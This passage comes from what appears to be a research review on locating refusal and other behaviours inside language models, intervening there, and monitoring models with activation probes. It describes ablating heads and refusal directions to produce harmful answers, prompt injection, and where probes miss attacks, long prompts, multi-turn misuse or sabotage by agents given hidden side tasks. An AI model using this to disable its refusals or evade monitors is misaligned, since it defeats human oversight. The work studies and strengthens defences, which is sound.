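Yin and colleagues consider ablation an impractical remedy, partly because of self-repair and because it could damage other abilities. They instead fine-tuned two models on the 700 of 40,000 examples with the largest drops in the refusal signal. The share of harmful answers on one benchmark fell from 32.0 to 5.0 per cent in one model and from 31.2 to 3.0 per cent in the other. Accuracy on a difficult knowledge test fell by about one percentage point or less.

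### A few heads or dozens

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, disabled increasing numbers of attention heads in four chat models, starting with those that contributed most to the refusal direction. The models gave substantially more harmful answers once a moderate number of heads were disabled. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a harmful request with 50 of its 1,024 heads disabled.

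Other researchers have found no single head that is necessary for refusal. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found no such head or layer in one small model, but did not test its MLPs. In OLMo-3-7B, Reblitz-Richardson attributed 11.7 per cent of the heads' refusal-specific contribution to the strongest head, 45 per cent to the top ten and 80 per cent to the top 67. MLPs supplied 38 per cent of what the model wrote at the decision token. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, patched single heads in Llama-3.1-8B to correct mistaken refusals of harmless requests, and succeeded at most about 6 per cent of the time.

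These results are compatible because a cut set of fifty heads need not contain a single point of failure. Removing many heads also damages the model in other ways. With 200 heads removed, 46 per cent of Qwen-7B's replies were vague statements that it did not understand.

A direction can be critical even when no single head is, because many heads and MLPs can add to the same direction in the residual stream. Removing that direction removes all of their contributions to it at once. An analyst who looks for single points of failure only among heads will miss the direction.

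Whether refusal has one mechanism or many also depends on what counts as refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven groups of requests that models decline, including dangerous requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond a model's abilities. Each group had its own direction, and the similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical. Strengthening any of these directions made the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model phrased its refusals. But with the direction for dangerous requests removed, the model still declined roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the incomplete or unsupported requests. There may therefore be a single point of failure for the top event "fails to refuse a dangerous request" but not for the broader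 event "fails to decline any request it should".

Researchers also disagree about which layers contain the important heads:

| Source | How the researchers selected heads | Models | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Contribution to the refusal direction | Llama-2-7B and three others | Mostly middle to upper layers |
| *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis* | Contribution to a direction shared by two kinds of refusal | Llama and Qwen | Last fifth of the layers |
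| *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis* | The same | Gemma | Spread from 12 to 60 per cent of the way up |
| *When Thinking Backfires* | Attention to an empty reasoning section | Reasoning models | Mostly lower layers |

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) uses the same measure for every model, so the contrast between Gemma and the other two reflects a difference between models. The lower-layer result in *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) comes from a different measure. A head that attends to an empty reasoning section may supply information that later heads turn into a refusal, and a measure based on the refusal direction would score the later heads higher.

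Different models can also base refusal on different information. Reblitz-Richardson patched the part of the activations that represents moral content between matched pairs of requests. In OLMo-3-7B, this part carried 66 per cent of the effect on moral judgement but only 24 per cent of the effect on refusal, which depended mostly on a simpler signal of harm. With 42 pairs, the uncertainty interval for this gap includes zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 79 and 85 per cent. Removing the refusal direction was much less specific in Llama, where it lowered the accuracy of moral judgements from 75 to 60 per cent, than in OLMo, where accuracy fell only from 75 to 73 per cent.

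Findings about which attention heads and directions matter for refusal differ mostly because studies remove different units. Disagreement about where refusal is located in the model comes more from differences between the models and measures used.

### Switching off heads during training

Huang and colleagues responded to the concentration they found by making heads unreliable during training. Their method, attention head dropout, starts with a model that already refuses harmful requests and collects its responses to 256 harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones. It then trains the model to reproduce these responses. On harmful instructions, each head has a 50 per cent chance of being off at any training step, and the method doubles the output of the remaining heads to compensate. On harmless instructions, every head stays on. The training loss is

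0.2 × (loss on harmful instructions, half the heads off) + 0.8 × (loss on harmless instructions, all heads on)

If each attention head is switched off independently with probability 0.5 at each training step, ten particular heads are all available in only about one step in a thousand (0.5¹⁰). Training therefore favours refusals that work with many different combinations of heads over refusals that need those ten. All the heads are switched back on after training.

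The table shows the rate of harmful answers under four kinds of attack, along with two possible drawbacks of the training. Each cell gives the percentage before and after training.

| Model | Harmful answers, range across attacks | Accuracy on a broad knowledge test | Refusals of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 38–100 → 0–0.7 | 46.4 → 45.6 | 79.1 → 81.1 |
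| Llama-3-8B | 74–100 → 0–1.3 | 65.0 → 63.8 | 62.6 → 60.2 |
| Qwen-7B | 81–100 → 0–2 | 54.2 → 53.2 | 54.3 → 54.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 75–100 → 0.7–21 | 69.9 → 70.0 | 14.5 → 13.3 |

The trained models lost little capability. The largest drop in the seven tests was 2.5 percentage points, on science questions in Llama-2-7B. When Huang and colleagues disabled heads again after training, harmful answers increased more slowly than before, which suggests that refusal had spread across more heads. But they compared the trained models with the originals, so part of the improvement may come from the extra safety training rather than from dropout.

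Spreading refusal over more heads does not remove a direction that they all share, so that direction remains a single point of failure. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) suggests one reason models develop such a direction. If every refusal in the training data starts with the same token, all the examples push the activations in a similar direction. Using several openings about equally often spreads these changes over more directions and can make refusal less vulnerable to the loss of one.

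### Training several refusal pathways

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tackle the shared direction itself. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Search for a direction on which the current model's refusals depend.
2. Add it to a list of all the directions found so far.
3. Train the model to refuse 5,000 harmful prompts while blocking every direction on the list.
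4. On 4,700 harmless prompts, with nothing blocked, train the model to stay close to the original model's outputs.

The third and fourth steps happen together, and the training loss is

(loss on refusals, with the listed directions blocked) + λ × (difference from the original model on harmless prompts)

Coalson and Hong ran ten rounds and kept the version that gave the fewest harmful answers to 50 separate prompts. The weight λ sets the balance between safety and usefulness. In Gemma2-2B, raising it from 0 to 2 increased compliance with harmless requests from 40.8 to 94.5 per cent, while the success rate of attacks rose from 0.1 to 1.8 per cent. They used λ = 1 for the main results, shown here as percentages before and after training:

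| Model | Attack success, average of six attacks | Accuracy on six general tests | Compliance with harmless requests that sound harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 14.2 → 1.0 | 58.5 → 57.9 | 72 → 46 |
| Llama3-8B | 10.9 → 0.5 | 61.2 → 61.0 | 98 → 92 |
| Gemma2-2B | 40.9 → 1.1 | 61.2 → 60.3 | 98 → 88 |
| Gemma2-9B | 47.5 → 4.6 | 67.5 → 67.1 | 100 → 76 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5 → 1.1 | 68.4 → 68.0 | 94 → 96 |

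General accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in every model. The main drawback was that four of the five models refused more harmless requests, although each figure in the last column comes from only 50 prompts. The average score for multi-turn conversation fell from 6.6 to 6.3 out of 10. One kind of attack still succeeded against Gemma2-9B 21.5 per cent of the time.

Coalson and Hong's redundancy method was not clearly safer than the best alternative, which trains the model to withstand harmful disturbances to its activations. Attacks succeeded 1.6 per cent of the time on average against their method and 2.1 per cent against the alternative, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Their method had a clearer advantage on harmless requests. The model complied with 88.5 per cent of these on average under their method, compared with 77.6 per cent under the alternative.

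To test whether the pathways were independent, Coalson and Hong removed the ten learned directions from Llama3-8B cumulatively. With all ten removed, the rate of harmful answers rose only from 0 to 1 per cent. It rose to 97 per cent in a comparison model that was trained with only the newest direction blocked in each round, rather than all the earlier ones.

This doesn't show that the model has ten independent pathways. Directions six to ten were barely active on any prompt, and some other mechanism must produce the refusals that remain after all ten are removed. Coalson and Hong suspect that later rounds created mechanisms that no single direction captures. They never removed this other mechanism, so the results would look the same if refusal now depended on it entirely. Adding any one of three learned directions made the model refuse more than 90 per cent of harmless requests, but those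 directions might work through the same mechanism.

The term "fail-closed" is also too strong for redundancy. A fail-closed valve shuts when it loses power, but this model has no built-in default to refusal if all its pathways fail.

Redundant pathways can also fail from a common cause. Attacks on the trained Llama3-8B weakened its five active directions at the same time, by 10 to 58 per cent, though no attack fully suppressed all five. A prompt that the model does not represent as harmful could disable every pathway at once if they all depend on harm features like those Yeo and colleagues found.

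## Intervening at a bottleneck: does it change behaviour as intended

An overseer who knows that a computation passes through a site still has to find out whether changing the activations there can control the result. The best evidence that it can comes from Variengien and Winsor, who used request-patching to defend models against prompt injection, in which text inserted into a prompt diverts the model from its task.

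### Overwriting a distracted request

Each untrusted prompt contained a story, a distracting passage and a question about the city in the story. The trusted prompt contained a story and the same question, but no distracting passage. Variengien and Winsor ran the model on each untrusted prompt and replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value from the trusted prompt, in the middle layer where request-patching works best. A person had to check the model's answer only to the trusted prompt, and did not need to know the right answers to the untrusted ones.

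They wrote a different distracting passage for each of two models. The one for Pythia-410m announced that the next story was set in a certain city. The one for Pythia-12b stated seven times, in Russian, that the story took place in a certain city. As a control, they used a plain order to give one answer to every question, which neither model followed. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after the patch:

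| Model | No distraction | Passage written for the small model | Passage written for the large model | Control passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | 97 → 100 | 0 → 70.5 | 84 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Pythia-12b | 100 → 98 | 90.5 → 89.5 | 15.5 → 97.5 | 100 → 98.5 |

The patch undid most of the damage, and it cost Pythia-12b at most two percentage points where there was little to repair.

Variengien and Winsor point out that they supervise only the request and cannot ensure that the model reads the story correctly. An injected passage that changed the facts of the story might still mislead a patched model. The patch worked even though the Russian passage named a false city, but the method doesn't guarantee this. The overseer also needs a trusted prompt that asks the right question. This was easy here because every prompt asked the same question, but overseeing an assistant that receives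 different questions would require a matching trusted prompt for each.

### Editing facts where tracing does not find them

Research on editing facts had already cast doubt on the link between locating a computation and controlling it. Meng and colleagues had used causal tracing to decide where to apply ROME, a method that rewrites the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer about a subject. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked that choice fact by fact in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. For 652 facts, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit there. If p is the probability of the new answer, success is

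(p after the edit − p before) / (1 − p before)

Edits scored above 96 per cent on average at every tested layer except the last, even though tracing located many of the facts in layers other than the one edited. At layer 6, where edits are usually made, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to change (correlation −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

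ROME edits succeed at almost every layer, which leaves little variation in success for tracing to explain. But tracing also predicted success poorly for other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact, where it explained at most 3.2 per cent more of the variance. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute, and that tracing and editing are ways of answering different questions. Causal tracing is a denoising test, so it never showed that a fact had to pass through the site. That limitation cannot be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues found much the same when they located facts by zeroing activations.

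An edit can also succeed at a site that plays no special part in the behaviour. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) started from an earlier method that makes Alpaca-7B more truthful by adding a vector at 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. The method uses the heads whose activations let probes best separate true answers from false ones. The simple vectors worked much better at these heads than at 16 random ones. But when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads, the random heads did as well as the chosen ones. They also tried editing 24 random heads one at a time. For five of these, editing the single head worked as well as fine-tuning the model, though none of the five had stood out in the probes.

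These results matter more to an overseer who wants to block a behaviour than to one who wants to add it, because a successful edit at one head is no evidence that the behaviour depends on that head. To add a behaviour, an overseer can edit any of several sites.

Location may also matter when someone is trying to recover what an overseer has removed. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) makes this case for knowledge.

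*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) proposes editing the MLPs that look up a fact rather than the later components that extract the answer, because an adversary might find another way to extract knowledge that is still in the residual stream. Such proposals are hard to test because nobody knows independently where an ordinary model stores a fact. *LACUNA* (2026) avoids this problem by using a test model in which the researchers choose where the data will be stored before training on it.

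### A located decision that resists steering

Steering means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations, or subtracting it, during the forward pass. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, J. and Rajbhar (2026) studied how five models decide whether to write a plus or a minus in the middle of a calculation. They compared how well they could locate this decision with how well they could steer it. In one case, Qwen-2.5-72B answered 323 instead of 83 because it wrote one wrong minus, though every other step was correct.

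They collected sign errors from two tasks, determinants of 4 × 4 matrices and integration by parts. They replayed each model's solution up to the wrong sign and decoded the residual stream after every layer to see which sign scored higher. The wrong sign's lead was largest in the last quarter of the layers in 70 to 100 per cent of errors, depending on the model and task.

They then estimated a direction for "minus" and subtracted it at the late layers that contributed most to the sign. The table shows the results at the highest dose, with determinants before the slash and integrals after it:

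| Model | Determinant errors decided late | Wrong minuses flipped | Correct minuses broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 39% / 54% | 59% / 37% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 34% / 76% | 63% / 75% |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | 3% / 4% | 1% / 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 35% / 81% | 95% / 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 28% / 37% | 42% / 0% |

A random direction of the same size flipped only 1 of 923 signs, so the size of the intervention alone does not explain the effects in the four models other than Phi-4. Phi-4 had the most consistently late decision and barely responded, as Agarwal and colleagues had predicted before scoring the held-out cases. They give four reasons why locating a decision does not guarantee control over it.

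Redundancy is the best-supported explanation. Several layers write the sign along the same direction, so if an intervention misses some of them, the rest can compensate. In Phi-4, about 15 layers contribute. Ablating the 15 largest contributors lowered the wrong sign's lead by only 1.34 logits, compared with a median lead of 17.8.

Another reason is that some layers oppose each other. In Qwen, layers 75 and 78 push towards a minus regardless of the right answer, while layer 77 pushes against them when the model is writing a plus. Steering acts on layers 75 and 78 but not on layer 77, so its effect depends partly on a layer it leaves alone.

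Agarwal and colleagues also distinguish stamps, layers that always push towards minus, from amplifiers, which strengthen whichever sign is already ahead. They argue that subtraction works well against stamps but poorly against amplifiers, and that Phi-4 has both. Their own results fit this poorly, since Llama's most important layer is a pure amplifier, yet Llama was one of the easiest models to steer. Qwen has the clearest stamps but flipped less often.

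Their last reason is that the same subtraction shifts wrong answers more than matched correct ones. The counts for determinants don't show this. In all four steerable models, the share of correct minus signs lost was larger than the share of wrong ones flipped.

The size of the lead probably explains more about Phi-4 than either of the last two reasons. An intervention flips a sign only if it moves the logits by more than the lead, just as losing a component causes failure only if its contribution exceeds the margin. Even doses calibrated to each case flipped only about half of Phi-4's errors.

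The Phi-4 result is weaker evidence against intervening at true bottlenecks, because ablating the located layers hardly affected the sign, which means they were not necessary for it. Steering worked in Llama, where ablating five late layers together sharply cut the lead. Mistral is an exception, because steering flipped many signs even though the same kind of ablation did almost nothing. But the steering was crude, and it also broke 79 per cent of correct plus signs in determinants and 93 per cent in integrals.

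In the other steerable models, the direction mostly represents "minus" and does not distinguish a wrong minus from a right one. An overseer who used it to correct Llama's determinants would fix about a third of the wrong minuses and make nearly all the right ones wrong.

### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer a more general account of why a direction may have little effect. They measure a concept by the total probability of the tokens that express it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. For a small push along a vector v, the change in this probability is approximately

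σ_p(Jv) × σ_p(r) × Corr_p(r, Jv)

J converts a small change at the site into changes in the logits, and r is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for all others. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability p.

The first factor, capacity, is how much the push changes the output. The second, responsiveness, depends on how likely the concept already is. If the concept's tokens have a total probability of P, responsiveness is √(P(1 − P)). This is 0.5 when P is 0.5 but only 0.01 when P is 0.0001, so the same push has a fiftieth of the effect. The third, alignment, measures whether the push favours the concept's tokens or others, and it can be negative.

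Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84 per cent, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95 per cent. Low alignment could make steering suppress the concept it was meant to promote. High capacity was confined to about 1 per cent of the dimensions in the residual stream. The best direction also changed with the context. The best direction from one context, when used in another, kept at most 40 per cent of the alignment of the best local direction, and less than 10 per cent in early layers.

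One of the paper's examples shows why the narrowest point may not be the best place to intervene. The prompt is "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", and the aim is to make the model answer "green". The last position has the highest capacity, as expected, since every answer passes through it. But the direction for "green" has an alignment of only 0.14 there, compared with 0.88 at the earlier word "green". A small push at that word has an estimated 3.2 times the effect of the same push at the last position.

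The account also explains why a direction that detects a concept well may steer poorly. An ordinary probe can rely on directions that later layers do not use. Shafran and Geva trained probes restricted to high-capacity directions, which they call causal probes. Median steering performance rose by 29 per cent overall, with gains ranging from 17 per cent in Llama to 118 per cent in Gemma, while median detection accuracy fell from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent. Part of the steering gain only brings probes level with a simpler method, since the difference between average activations with and without the concept often steered about as well.

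Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions while holding side effects fixed. The best direction for detection differed from the best for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, and the best steering directions were closer to the difference between averages. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) measured the angle between the detection and steering directions as nearly 0° for output format and about 83° for hallucination, but found that the angle did not predict whether steering would work.

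Patching and steering results sometimes agree. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies function vectors, which represent a task such as changing a verb to the past tense. For tasks that were easy to steer, patching at particular layers could fully restore the task in four or five of six models. For two tasks where the vectors failed, patching produced no recovery at any layer in five of the six.

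### Restoring a state or pushing the output

A patch that restores a state the model normally uses has an advantage over one that only produces the right answer, because later layers can compute from that state. Shih and colleagues showed this with the hidden bit in their grid task. When they kept the edited bit the same and changed the next move, the model's prediction changed to match the new move. In the D8 version, when the model generated the text itself, it followed the edited path about 86 per cent of the time at each of the next three steps.

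Function vectors did not work this way. Shih and colleagues tested one model on translating English to Spanish and another on putting verbs in the past tense. They shuffled the answers in the prompt's examples so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced the last position's activations with those from an unshuffled prompt, at one layer and all later layers, and used the effect as a reference. Patching only the first of these layers had less than 2 per cent of that effect.

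Adding a function vector at the same layer produced 54 per cent of the effect in Qwen and 82 per cent in Llama. But the vectors were much longer than the typical natural difference between the two prompts, 77 times as long in Qwen and 26 times in Llama, and they had little effect when scaled down to match it. In Qwen, adding vectors of the same length as the original function vector in several other structured directions also changed the answer.

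Shih and colleagues intervened at blocks 7 and 8, which may be too early for the last position to hold the task. If so, the patch would be expected to fail, because the information reaches that position only in later layers. The steering result is still a warning that strong enough steering can change the answer at a site that does not yet carry the relevant information.

### Trying a small dose first

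Location is a poor guide to control, so an overseer could test a weak intervention before using a strong one. Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026) did this in *Predictive Memory Localization*, using 3,000 questions on Qwen3-1.7B. They steered the model towards or away from an answer and checked whether this damaged its answers to closely related questions and to unrelated ones. They counted an effect as clean if it exceeded a threshold based on random directions and neither kind of damage did.

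They then tried to forecast the results of strong doses from features of the located direction, the model's response to a dose of 0.1, or both. The table gives the accuracy of these forecasts on 500 of the questions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Outcome at doses of 0.25 and 0.5 | Basic information only | Adding location | Adding location and the small dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean effect | 0.670 | 0.670 | 0.783 |
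| Damage to related answers | 0.577 | 0.568 | 0.840 |
| Damage to unrelated answers | 0.537 | 0.535 | 0.822 |

Trying the intervention at a small dose helped predict its side effects, while knowing more about the located direction added almost nothing. The result held in two other small models.

Jing and colleagues also built a selector that sets the dose or skips the intervention. Compared with a fixed dose, it reduced damage to related answers from 6.0 to 1.8 per cent when suppressing an answer, and from 5.2 to 2.2 per cent when promoting one. It skipped about 40 to 45 per cent of cases. Its benefit over doing nothing was small, and not statistically clear for promoting answers. All these figures measure the gap between two given answers. When the models wrote freely, steering did not reliably turn wrong answers into right ones.

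### Damage to other abilities

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measured how much steering is possible within a fixed limit on damage. Raj tried to strengthen and weaken seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which makes 56 combinations. For each, he chose the most effective dose that kept losses on three multiple-choice tests within that limit, then checked it on new data.

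| Permitted loss of accuracy | Combinations with a usable dose | Still effective and within the limit on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 |
| 3 percentage points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 |
| 5 percentage points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 |

The steering effects carried over well to new data, so the main obstacle under the strictest limit was damage to other abilities. Some of the failures under that limit may be due to the small samples, because Raj required strong evidence that each loss stayed within it.

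Steering also worsened results on tests outside the protected three. At the three-point limit, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by an average of 10 percentage points, although the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 combinations. Perplexity on ordinary text rose by 6.6 per cent. Steering was also less reliable when the models wrote full answers. Sycophancy moved in the intended direction, but hallucination increased whether Raj steered towards it or away from it, and steering towards refusal did not increase refusals.

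Steering can weaken a model's safety behaviour even when it largely preserves general abilities. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests and to stay closer to their source material. The steering worked and largely preserved general abilities and related behaviours on familiar kinds of prompt, but it consistently failed to preserve the related behaviours when the kind of prompt changed. A model could therefore pass its safety tests after steering and still behave unsafely in use.

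The damage an intervention does depends partly on how the model organises its knowledge. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) applies three methods for removing knowledge to models that differ in how much structure the unwanted knowledge shares with other knowledge. With the same data and methods, models with less shared structure lost less of the knowledge they were supposed to keep.

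### Conditions for an intervention site

To block a behaviour, an overseer needs to intervene at a site that the behaviour depends on in the full model, or at a set of sites that together cut every route to it. It is less important that a site be necessary when adding a behaviour, as the edits at random heads show, but the new answer may not appear if another route still carries the old one.

The site must also be responsive, meaning that a change of about the size that occurs naturally should move the output in the intended direction by more than the margin. Trying changes of several sizes tests this directly, and starting with a small one limits the harm if the intervention goes wrong.

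To check that an intervention changes only the intended behaviour, the overseer should test it on closely related cases as well as unrelated benchmarks. These should include cases where the same behaviour is already correct, such as minus signs that belong in a determinant, along with neighbouring facts and related safety behaviours.

The intervention's effect must hold across inputs, including new phrasings, longer answers and prompts written by an attacker. It must also hold after the model changes. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) studies components located before further training changes the weights, and finds that gradient-based methods are better at identifying the ones that will matter afterwards.

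The sites with the clearest evidence each fall short of at least one condition or have not faced the full test:

| Site | Necessary | Responsive | Specific | Stable across inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last position in the middle layers, for the request in Pythia | Yes | Yes | Little harm on control prompts, other abilities untested | Tested as a defence on one question with one-word answers |
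| Super weight in Llama-7B | Yes | Yes | No, its removal disrupts almost everything | Yes |
| Late layers in Llama-3.3-70B, for the sign | Largely, as a group of five | Yes | No, steering breaks correct minuses | Stronger for integrals than for determinants |
| Late layers in Phi-4, for the sign | No | No | Few signs of any kind changed | Resistant in both tasks |

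## Monitoring at a bottleneck: where probes read and how well they do

A monitor can work at a site that meets none of the conditions for intervention, because it only has to read a property reliably and soon enough for someone to act. Developers already run such monitors. Google has deployed probes on Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model that reviews the text.

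Google, the AI developer Reflection AI and the research organisation FAR.AI published detailed results for probes in 2026. Each team chose where its probes read based on convention or accuracy, and none describes using patching to find a bottleneck first.

### From activations to an alarm

To train a probe, researchers collect texts with labels such as "harmful" and "harmless", run them through the model and save the activations at a chosen layer. The simplest probe multiplies the activation vector x_j at each token j by a learned vector w:

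s_j = w · x_j

The probe then combines the token scores into one score s for the whole text and raises an alarm if σ(s + b) exceeds a threshold, where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the probe's weights w and bias b until harmful texts score close to 1 and harmless ones close to 0, while the model's weights stay fixed. The probe adds very little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. Anthropic found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2 per cent of the model's size.

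Researchers usually choose which layer to probe by trying several and keeping the most accurate. They also have to choose which tokens to read. Tillman and Mossing (2025) found in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* that averaging activations over a passage worked substantially worse than reading only its last token, which fits the evidence that information gathers there. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) leave out the chat-template tokens because their text is the same in every example. However, the activations at those tokens can still differ between examples, and refusal features are most active at tokens of this kind.

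The rule for combining token scores, called pooling, matters most in long prompts. Suppose a harmful request takes up 10 tokens of a 1,000-token prompt, and the probe gives those tokens +5 and all the others −1. The mean score is −0.94 and the maximum is +5, so a probe that uses the mean misses the request, while one that uses the maximum flags it. But with the maximum, any harmless token can cause a false alarm. If one token in 100,000 gets a high score by accident, about 1 per cent of harmless 1,000-token prompts are flagged, and so are almost all harmless million-token prompts.

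### Ten tokens in a million

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, ran into both problems. Their probes read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash at every token of the user's prompt. They trained most of the probes only on shorter prompts, then tested them on prompts padded with computer code to nearly a million tokens. The table shows error rates in per cent for four ways of pooling and for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a text monitor:

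| Monitor | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, very long prompts | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, very long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 1.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 |
| Learned weights over all tokens | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.3 | 7.8 | 15.3 | 0.4 |
| Highest average over ten adjacent tokens | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 |
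| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 |

All four probes read the same layer, so their results differ because of how they combine information across tokens. Averaging over the whole prompt dilutes the signal from a short request in a long prompt, while taking the highest-scoring tokens finds the request but causes more false alarms. Averaging over short windows is a workable compromise. Training a probe on long prompts also worked, but required 22 times the resources.

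Kramár and colleagues combined nine error rates into one figure, weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses. The combined figure was 2.6 per cent for the windowed probe, 2.0 per cent for Flash and 6.2 per cent for the probe that averages. The windowed probe missed 26 per cent of conversations that become harmful over several turns, a much worse result than on the attacks in the table. Flash missed 14 per cent of those conversations but cost more than ten thousand times as much to run.

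The two monitors can be combined in a cascade, where the probe classifies the clear cases alone and passes uncertain ones to the language model. Sending 8 per cent of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either monitor alone, although the error bars are wide. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use cascades that start with a probe.

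A probe that reads every token at one layer reads a complete cut between the prompt and the answer, though not a bottleneck. It therefore has to find a few relevant tokens among up to a million, which a true bottleneck would make unnecessary. The probe also doesn't read later layers, and anything the model computes there can reach the probe's layer only through a sampled token.

### Locating harm in long agent sessions

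An agent session may contain hours of harmless work and one harmful command, so a monitor should identify the harmful step as well as the session. Alfano, Stein and colleagues built a probe of about 350,000 parameters to do this on Beam, Reflection AI's 501-billion-parameter model (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, 2026). At every token, the probe reads the 5,120 numbers that enter block 26, compresses them to 64 and updates a running memory of 128 numbers.

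A language model divided 52,387 training conversations into more than a million chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation, and labelled them as harmful or harmless. Alfano and colleagues then set each monitor's thresholds so that it flagged at most 5 per cent of harmless sessions in a validation set. On new sessions, the results in per cent were:

| Monitor | Harmful chunks caught | Harmless chunks flagged | Harmful sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged |
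|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe with memory | 93.1 | 10.8 | 94.1 | 5.4 |
| Probe without memory | 83.3 | 8.7 | 92.7 | 5.3 |
| Kimi K3 reading the text | 72.7 | 7.2 | 92.6 | 5.9 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash reading the text | 60.6 | 5.1 | 90.7 | 5.3 |

The probe's 20-percentage-point lead over Kimi K3 on harmful chunks overstates its advantage, because it also flagged more harmless chunks. On a scale that compares monitors at equal false-alarm rates, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.884 and Kimi K3 scored 0.781. The monitors caught almost the same share of harmful sessions, so the probe's strength is locating harm within a session. The probe had also trained on labels from the same process that produced the test labels, whereas the text monitors had only a prompt.

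Memory helped considerably with chunks, even though attention had already given each token access to all earlier tokens. The activation at a single token evidently doesn't hold everything the probe needs in a form that a small classifier can read.

In 66 per cent of the harmful sessions, the first alarm came before or during the first harmful chunk. In 28 per cent it came later, and in 6 per cent it never came. For an overseer who wants to stop an action before it happens, this timing matters more than the 94 per cent of sessions caught.

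The probe flagged 0.56 per cent of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source, and Kimi K3, which scored whole sessions, flagged 0.03 per cent. Running the probe on an extra processor reduced the model's output by 0.6 per cent with 64 simultaneous users. When the probe shared a processor with the model, output fell by 4.8 per cent and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

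Alfano and colleagues compared three layers for each of six probe designs. On validation data, three designs worked best at layer 26 and the other three at layer 30. The model was the same throughout, so the layer where a probe is most accurate depends partly on the probe's design and is a poor guide to where the model uses the information.

### One token or many layers and tokens

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) compared probes that read a single token with probes that combine information from many. They trained the probes on about 153,000 transcripts, half of which contained a statement the model had reason to know was false. They then tested the probes on agents that had a legitimate task and, in some runs, were also told to carry out a hidden side task.

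After each of the agent's actions, the researchers appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They filled in "Yes" and "No" as alternative replies, scored each with the probe, and used the difference between the two scores. Every probe read six layers, between 30 and 90 per cent of the way up the model. Two of the four designs read only the last token of the reply and averaged the results from separate layers. The other two, called EFC and axial, combined information across layers and all the tokens of the question and reply.

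The main measure was the chance that a randomly chosen sabotage step scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. The best probe reached 98.7 per cent on one set of tasks and 98.0 per cent on another, compared with 97.7 and 97.6 per cent for the best text monitors. The difference was much larger at a strict threshold that allowed false alarms on 1 per cent of honest steps, where EFC caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps by Qwen3.5-397B than Kimi K3 did.

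The probes had one advantage in this comparison, because they read from a model that had processed its own instructions, including the side task, whereas the text monitors had access to neither the agent's reasoning nor its system prompt. Hollinsworth and colleagues set the thresholds for both the probes and the text monitors on the test data.

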